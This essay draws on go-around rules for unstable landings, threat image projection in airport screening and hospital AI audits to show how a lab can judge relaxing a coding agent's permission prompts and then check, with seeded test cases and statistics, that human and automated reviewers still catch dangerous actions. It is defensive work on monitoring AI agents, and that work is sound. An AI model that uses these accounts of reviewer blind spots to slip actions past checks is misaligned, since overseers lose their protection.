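An approach to landing is unstable if the aircraft is outside set limits for speed, descent rate, flight path, engine power or the position of its flaps and wheels. Airlines typically require the approach to be stable by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather. If it isn't, the crew must go around, abandoning the landing and climbing away. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, cites earlier analyses in which 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches were unstable and the crews landed anyway in 95 to 97 per cent of those cases.

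There is a good case that the rule is too strict. The 97 per cent includes crews who were slightly fast at 900 feet and corrected their speed well before landing. Pilots surveyed in the study thought they could safely correct speed and descent rate until about 500 feet. Many airlines' monitoring programmes flag an approach only when it breaks more than one limit, so managers also seem to regard small deviations as harmless. Going around has its own dangers, and crews report that one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. AIN's *FSF Study Recommends New Go-around SOPs* (2016) gives an estimate of 330 airline go-arounds a day under full compliance, of which 33 would be potentially hazardous at the rate crews report.

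Crews also seem to use some judgement, since they were more likely to obey the rule when conditions were worse. The survey had 2,340 respondents, and it randomly assigned those who had experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing to describe one or the other. Wind shear was a factor in 20 per cent of the go-arounds and 13 per cent of the unstable landings. A wet or otherwise contaminated runway was a factor in 12 and 6 per cent respectively.

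But the same survey supports the opposite reading, that the industry has come to accept a dangerous habit. Blajev and Curtis call it a recipe for the normalisation of deviance. On a six-point scale, pilots who had landed rated the statement that they should not have made that decision at 4.15 on average, against 1.43 for those who had gone around. Fewer than half of the pilots who had landed had discussed going around at the time. Managers knew little about the problem, and those willing to estimate the industry's compliance put it at about 20 per cent on average, when the true figure was about 3. A couple of airlines said that their crews complied nearly all the time, so it is possible to follow the rule.

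It is also unclear whether pilots break the rule because they disagree with it. Those who landed agreed with their company's policy almost as much as those who went around (4.24 versus 4.29 out of six). In the first experiment of a later simulator study, 34 of the 36 pilots were satisfied with their airline's criteria.

Accident figures show that landing after an unstable approach is more dangerous than landing after a stable one. In a 16-year study of aircraft that ran off the runway on landing, 48 per cent had made an unstable approach. If 3.4 per cent of all landings follow an unstable approach, such a landing is about 26 times as likely to end off the runway as a stable one. In Boeing's figures, 32 per cent of aircraft that overran the end of the runway had made an unstable approach, which gives a ratio of about 13. IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches* lists unstable approaches as a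 contributing factor in 26 per cent of approach and landing accidents from 2016 to 2020, which gives a ratio of about 10. These estimates are rough because they combine sources with different years and definitions, but all three indicate a higher risk after an unstable approach.

### Moving the limit

Blajev and Curtis proposed moving the compulsory decision to a lower height. Crews would select the final landing configuration by 1,000 feet and should be stable by 500 feet. If they were not, they could continue as long as they could still correct the problem. If the aircraft was still unstable at 300 feet, they would have to go around immediately. One pilot would call out the aircraft's state at each height, so that any decision to continue was made aloud.

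The 300-foot figure came from a worst-case calculation. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute, twice the normal rate, with its engines idling may need eight seconds to regain enough power to climb. In that time it loses 1,500 ÷ 60 × 8 = 200 feet, which leaves 100 feet to spare.

The FAA and NASA then tested the idea in simulators. In *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, Campbell, Zaal and colleagues required pilots to land from unstable positions at different heights, however bad the approach. Landings from 300 feet were about as good as those from 500, but landings from 100 feet were significantly different because the pilots had too little time to correct. These results are much better evidence than the 97 per cent figure because they show where the danger begins.

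It doesn't show that crews would obey the new limit. In a further experiment that allowed go-arounds, some crews landed outside the proposed criteria, though in the Boeing 737 most were only one or two knots too fast. Ten of the 24 pilots found the criteria unacceptable, and several thought 300 feet was too low. The simulators also couldn't reproduce the pressure of a late flight full of passengers.

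Air Canada has tried a similar scheme in service, with the limit at 200 feet, and reported a 74 per cent fall in unstable approaches that continued to landing. Some of that fall might come from the new definition. But the rate at which its aircraft flew well above the correct path between 1,000 and 200 feet also fell, from 1.65 to 0.37, which a new definition wouldn't explain. The lower limit may not explain all of the improvement, because the comparison is with 2019, before the pandemic disrupted air travel, and the airline changed its procedures at the same time. An operator described in Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 3* also chose 200 feet, a height that Campbell and colleagues did not test.

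On this evidence, the old rule was too strict at 1,000 feet, but crews were wrong to treat that as permission to land from any height. The proposal corrects the rule only if crews stop at the new limit. If they continue past 300 feet as readily as they continued past 500, the industry will have formally accepted the violations and lost 200 feet of margin.

### What to require before adopting a practice

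The popularity of a workaround shouldn't count as evidence that it is safe. Almost all crews would continue to land whether the rule was needlessly strict or they had grown used to a danger that seldom caused an accident. A lab needs evidence that distinguishes the two cases.

The table applies this to an invented example. Suppose most users of a coding agent have written an allow-rule that lets it install packages (software components published by others) without asking, and the lab is considering making this the default. The main danger is a malicious package, perhaps with a name very close to that of a popular one.

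| Evidence to require | Go-around rule | Installing packages without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| An exact description of the practice | Continue to 300 feet if the problem is correctable | Install packages already on the project's approved list |
| The point at which danger rises | Between 300 and 100 feet in the simulators | Catch rates for malicious packages planted on and off the list |
| The harm the present rule causes | Hazardous go-arounds | Lost time, and users who switch off every prompt |
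| Signs that users discriminate | More go-arounds in wind shear | More refusals of unfamiliar packages than of familiar ones |
| Proof that the new limit holds | Crews go around at 300 feet | The agent stops at an unlisted package, even overnight |
| Objections from people who know the risk | Pilots who thought 300 feet too low | Security staff who have dealt with malicious packages |

Whether a lab should adopt a workaround often depends on exactly how it is described. "Developers install packages unasked" covers both a package the team has used for years and one that appeared online yesterday. The lab might reasonably allow installation without a prompt for packages on the approved list and keep the prompt for everything else.

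A clean record can't rule out a rare danger, as the shuttle's safe returns before the Challenger disaster show. If users have installed 30,000 packages this way without harm, the lab can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harm is below about one in 10,000 installations. At 100,000 installations a month, that still allows up to about ten harmful ones. Planted packages can reveal the weakness sooner, as the forced landings did in the simulator.

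The lab should require more evidence when a mistake could do more harm. Modest evidence is enough if mistakes are easy to reverse, but if a mistake could expose customers' data, the lab should have all six kinds of evidence and begin with a limited trial. The Flight Safety Foundation's reviewers asked for an operational trial of the new heights before the foundation formally adopted them, even though pilots had been flying that way for years.

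## Checking that a changed control still works

Suppose the lab in the package example goes ahead, and its coding agent now warns developers only about packages that aren't on the approved list. Developers might read the remaining warnings more carefully, or they might assume that the list has dealt with anything dangerous. To find out which, the lab needs a routine that starts before the change:

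1. Record the chosen measures for several weeks under the old control.
2. After the change, compare each measure with a second one that would expose a false reading.
3. Insert harmless test cases at a steady rate to measure the catch rate.
4. Repeat the tests when the agent, its access or its users change.
5. Decide before seeing any results which ones will bring back the old control.

### One override rate, three explanations

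Say the agent gave 10,000 warnings a month before the change, and developers overrode 6,000 of them. Afterwards, the override rate falls from 60 to 33 per cent. At least three things could explain this:

| What happened | Warnings | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
| The list removed 4,000 needless warnings | 6,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| Developers heeded more warnings | 10,000 | 3,333 | 33% |
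| Developers installed 4,000 packages by hand, outside the agent | 6,000 | 2,000 | 33% |

The number of warnings shows whether developers are heeding more of them. But the log of warnings looks the same whether the list has removed 4,000 needless warnings or developers have installed 4,000 packages without a check. Logs don't record workarounds that happen elsewhere, so the lab has to compare them with another source. Here it can list the new packages in a sample of projects and look for any that the agent has no record of installing.

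If the list really has removed needless warnings, a larger share of those that remain should be justified, which someone who knows the work can check on a random sample. If developers have become more careful, they should refuse more of the dangerous packages without refusing more of the safe ones. Other encouraging figures need a second measure too:

| Encouraging figure | What it might hide | What would expose it |
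|---|---|---|
| Fewer warnings | The control no longer recognises the danger | Test cases that should set off a warning |
| More refusals | Developers refuse harmless packages as well | Safe test cases that look similar |
| Faster answers | Developers don't read the warning | The catch rate among fast answers |
| Fewer reports of harm | People don't notice harm or don't report it | A search for malicious packages in randomly chosen projects |

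### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have used test cases in this way for many years. Real bombs are so rare in luggage that an airport can't judge its security officers by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), which adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. An officer who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. If it was, the officer inspects the X-ray again without the added image, in case the bag contains a real weapon.

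TIP is a form of seeded testing, in which harmless imitations of a danger appear among ordinary work. The largest public analysis, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,199,838 tests of 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The X-ray machines had no automated explosives detection, so the tests measured only the officers' performance.

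The researchers compared these scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who did better on TIP also did better on the covert tests. But the officers caught only 79 per cent of the real items, which was lower than their rate for the fictional ones, so a TIP score of 90 per cent doesn't mean an officer would find 90 per cent of real weapons.

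Some fictional weapons are too easy to recognise. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that 51 officers rated 600 test images and judged that 34 per cent had visible flaws, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Familiarity may also inflate scores. Officers' average TIP score rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from seeing the same images again. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90 per cent.

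A testing programme can also stop working without anyone noticing. GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that the US Transportation Security Administration ran some new X-ray machines without Threat Image Projection (TIP) for an extended period because the software was incompatible. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14 per cent of American airports sent no TIP results to the national database. The agency also struggled to keep its covert tests secret because local staff often had to recruit testers whom the officers might recognise. When a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports in 2015, officers did worse than they had with local testers. A deployer should therefore have someone outside the team write and schedule at least some of its tests.

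### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

People miss more dangers when dangers are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical scans and simulated luggage. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was present, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated, but its direction was consistent.

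Rarity probably helps explain why Anthropic's testers caught so much less than the participants in Yan's trial, though reading a permission prompt isn't the same as searching an image. Rarity may also matter more than tiredness. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, airport officers inspected simulated X-ray images for an hour, and their performance did not decline, with or without breaks.

Seeded tests make dangers less rare, so they can improve the performance they measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for the letters T and O among similar shapes. In one experiment, the researchers added test images and made one letter the target in 80 per cent of them. Students' detection of that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, which could be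 chance. If a lab's tests consist mostly of file deletions, developers may get better at spotting deletions but not data leaks.

The benefit of inserting test cases has limits in professional work too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people examine each scan.

Because of this effect, the lab must insert tests at the same rate before and after the change. If one warning in 1,000 concerns a dangerous package and the lab adds 30 tests, users see 31 dangers instead of one. The measured catch rate then applies only while the testing continues. A burst of tests just before an audit would also distort the result. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport officers improved when threats were frequent and kept that improvement after threats became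 rare again.

Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image made people even more inclined to answer "nothing there", while Becker and colleagues recommend feedback on test images. The difference is probably that feedback on every image mostly confirms that nothing was wrong, whereas feedback on test images alone reminds people that dangers occur. A lab should therefore tell developers the result of each test but not give them positive feedback on every harmless approval.

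### Testing reviewers without running the action

A deployer can swap the text of a prompt during real work, as Anthropic did with its testers, if it takes these precautions:

- The test command exists only as text on the screen, and the program that displays it has no means of running commands.
- The agent's real command waits. After the developer answers, the software explains that the prompt was a test and asks about the real command separately.
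- The software discards every other effect of the answer. Choosing "don't ask again" must not create an allow-rule, and a refusal must not reach the agent.
- File names and addresses in the test are invented, so nothing happens if a developer copies the command into another window.
- Testing stops during an outage or other emergency.

Before testing real staff, the deployer should approve a few test prompts itself in an isolated environment and confirm that nothing runs. It should also tell developers that tests occur, but not when. The airport officers knew that TIP was monitoring them, and secret tests could make people distrust every prompt.

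An automated reviewer is easier to test. The lab can copy a recorded session, insert a dangerous action and ask the reviewer for a verdict, with no tools connected. Each dangerous case needs a matching safe case. The lab should run each case several times, since the same reviewer can give different verdicts. It should also withhold some cases from the people who adjust the reviewer, as Apollo did with Anthropic.

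Such a replay can't show whether the action would have reached the reviewer, and Ji and colleagues found that many unsafe file edits didn't. A few tests should therefore start with the agent, in a disposable container with dummy data and no network access.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose developers refuse 60 per cent of the dangerous test packages before the change, and the lab wants to know if this has fallen to 40 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the 5 per cent level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80 per cent power). The number of tests in each period is:

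n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, and p is their average. 1.96 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With catch rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the formula gives (1.386 + 0.583)² / 0.04 = 96.9, which rounds up to 97 tests before the change and 97 after it.

A smaller fall requires many more. If the lab makes 3 per cent of its 6,000 monthly warnings into tests, it can run 180 a month:

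| Fall in catch rate | Tests in each period | Time at 180 tests a month |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 97 | About 16 days |
| 60% to 50% | 388 | About 2 months |
| 60% to 55% | 1,534 | About 8½ months |

Halving the size of the fall to be detected roughly quadruples the number of tests needed. With human reviewers, a lab can therefore expect to find large falls quickly but not small ones. An automated reviewer can judge thousands of recorded cases quickly, so the lab can look for smaller changes, such as a fall from 89 to 84 per cent, which takes 733 tests of each version to detect.

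If the lab runs too few tests, it can miss a real decline. With only 40 tests in each period, it would have a 43 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 40 per cent, so it would more likely find "no significant change" even though a third of the protection had been lost. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If a few developers answer most of them, one careless person can account for many of the misses, so the lab needs more tests from more people.

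These numbers are for judging a team, not an individual developer. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 tests per officer before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. They advise a stricter standard for scores that have consequences. A developer who sees 20 warnings a month, 3 per cent of them tests, would need about 14 years to reach 100 tests. One missed test is a reason to explain the danger to that developer, but not to discipline them.

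### Events that call for a fresh check

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance for American hospitals that covers checking AI after launch, according to AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings* reports that the guidance recommends testing a tool locally before deployment and monitoring its performance continuously. A summary in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) also lists regular audits for bias among the recommendations.

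This guidance is general, so hospitals still need to choose their measures. In *From Algorithm to Bedside*, Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking the number of alerts, override patterns, the time until staff act, later tests and treatments, patients' outcomes and differences between patient groups. They write that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. They also cite a study of a widely used AI sepsis alert at one large hospital, where the alert flagged 18 per cent of all hospitalisations but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Override rates alone could not have revealed those misses, because staff had no alert to override.

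Continuous monitoring can be light if certain events trigger a fuller check. In hospitals, these include new laboratory equipment and a change in the mix of patients. For an AI agent, the list might be:

| Event | What may have changed | First check |
|---|---|---|
| A new model in the agent or reviewer | How often dangerous actions occur and what they look like | The same seeded tests on the old and new versions |
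| New tools or data access | The harm a missed action can do | New test cases, before granting the access |
| Staffing changes | The number of agents each person supervises | The catch rate at the busiest times |
| A new user group | How well users understand the warning | A separate catch rate for that group |
| A software update | Whether the tests still run | One test from start to finish |

The separate rate for new users matters because an average can hide their results. If 900 experienced developers catch 60 per cent of dangerous packages and 100 newcomers catch 20 per cent, the overall rate is still 56 per cent.

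### Deciding in advance when to go back

People who have worked on a change will be tempted to explain away a bad result, so the lab should write down beforehand what result would make it reverse the change. For example, if developers refused 58 of 97 dangerous test packages before the change, the lab could restore the old warning if they refuse 44 or fewer of 97 afterwards. Forty-four is the highest number that would count as a significant fall at the 5 per cent level.

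The lab should apply this rule once, after all the tests are finished. If it checks at five evenly spaced points and acts on any significant result, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. If the agent causes actual harm, waiting for all 97 tests would be reckless. For example, if the agent installs a malicious package from the approved list, the lab should suspend automatic installation that day and investigate.

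A bad result doesn't always justify restoring the old control. If many developers are installing packages by hand, bringing back thousands of needless warnings would probably lead more of them to do so. The new control may also still be better than the old one after its performance declines. An automated reviewer whose catch rate had fallen from 89 to 79 per cent would still catch far more than Anthropic's testers did, so returning to manual prompts would make matters worse. The lab should instead restore the reviewer's previous version or remove the agent's access to whatever the reviewer no longer protects.

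The written rule should also name the person who makes the decision and set a date for it. The lab should keep the old settings and practise restoring them, since an update may have made them unusable. If nobody has entered the test results by the agreed date, the software should restore the old warning automatically.
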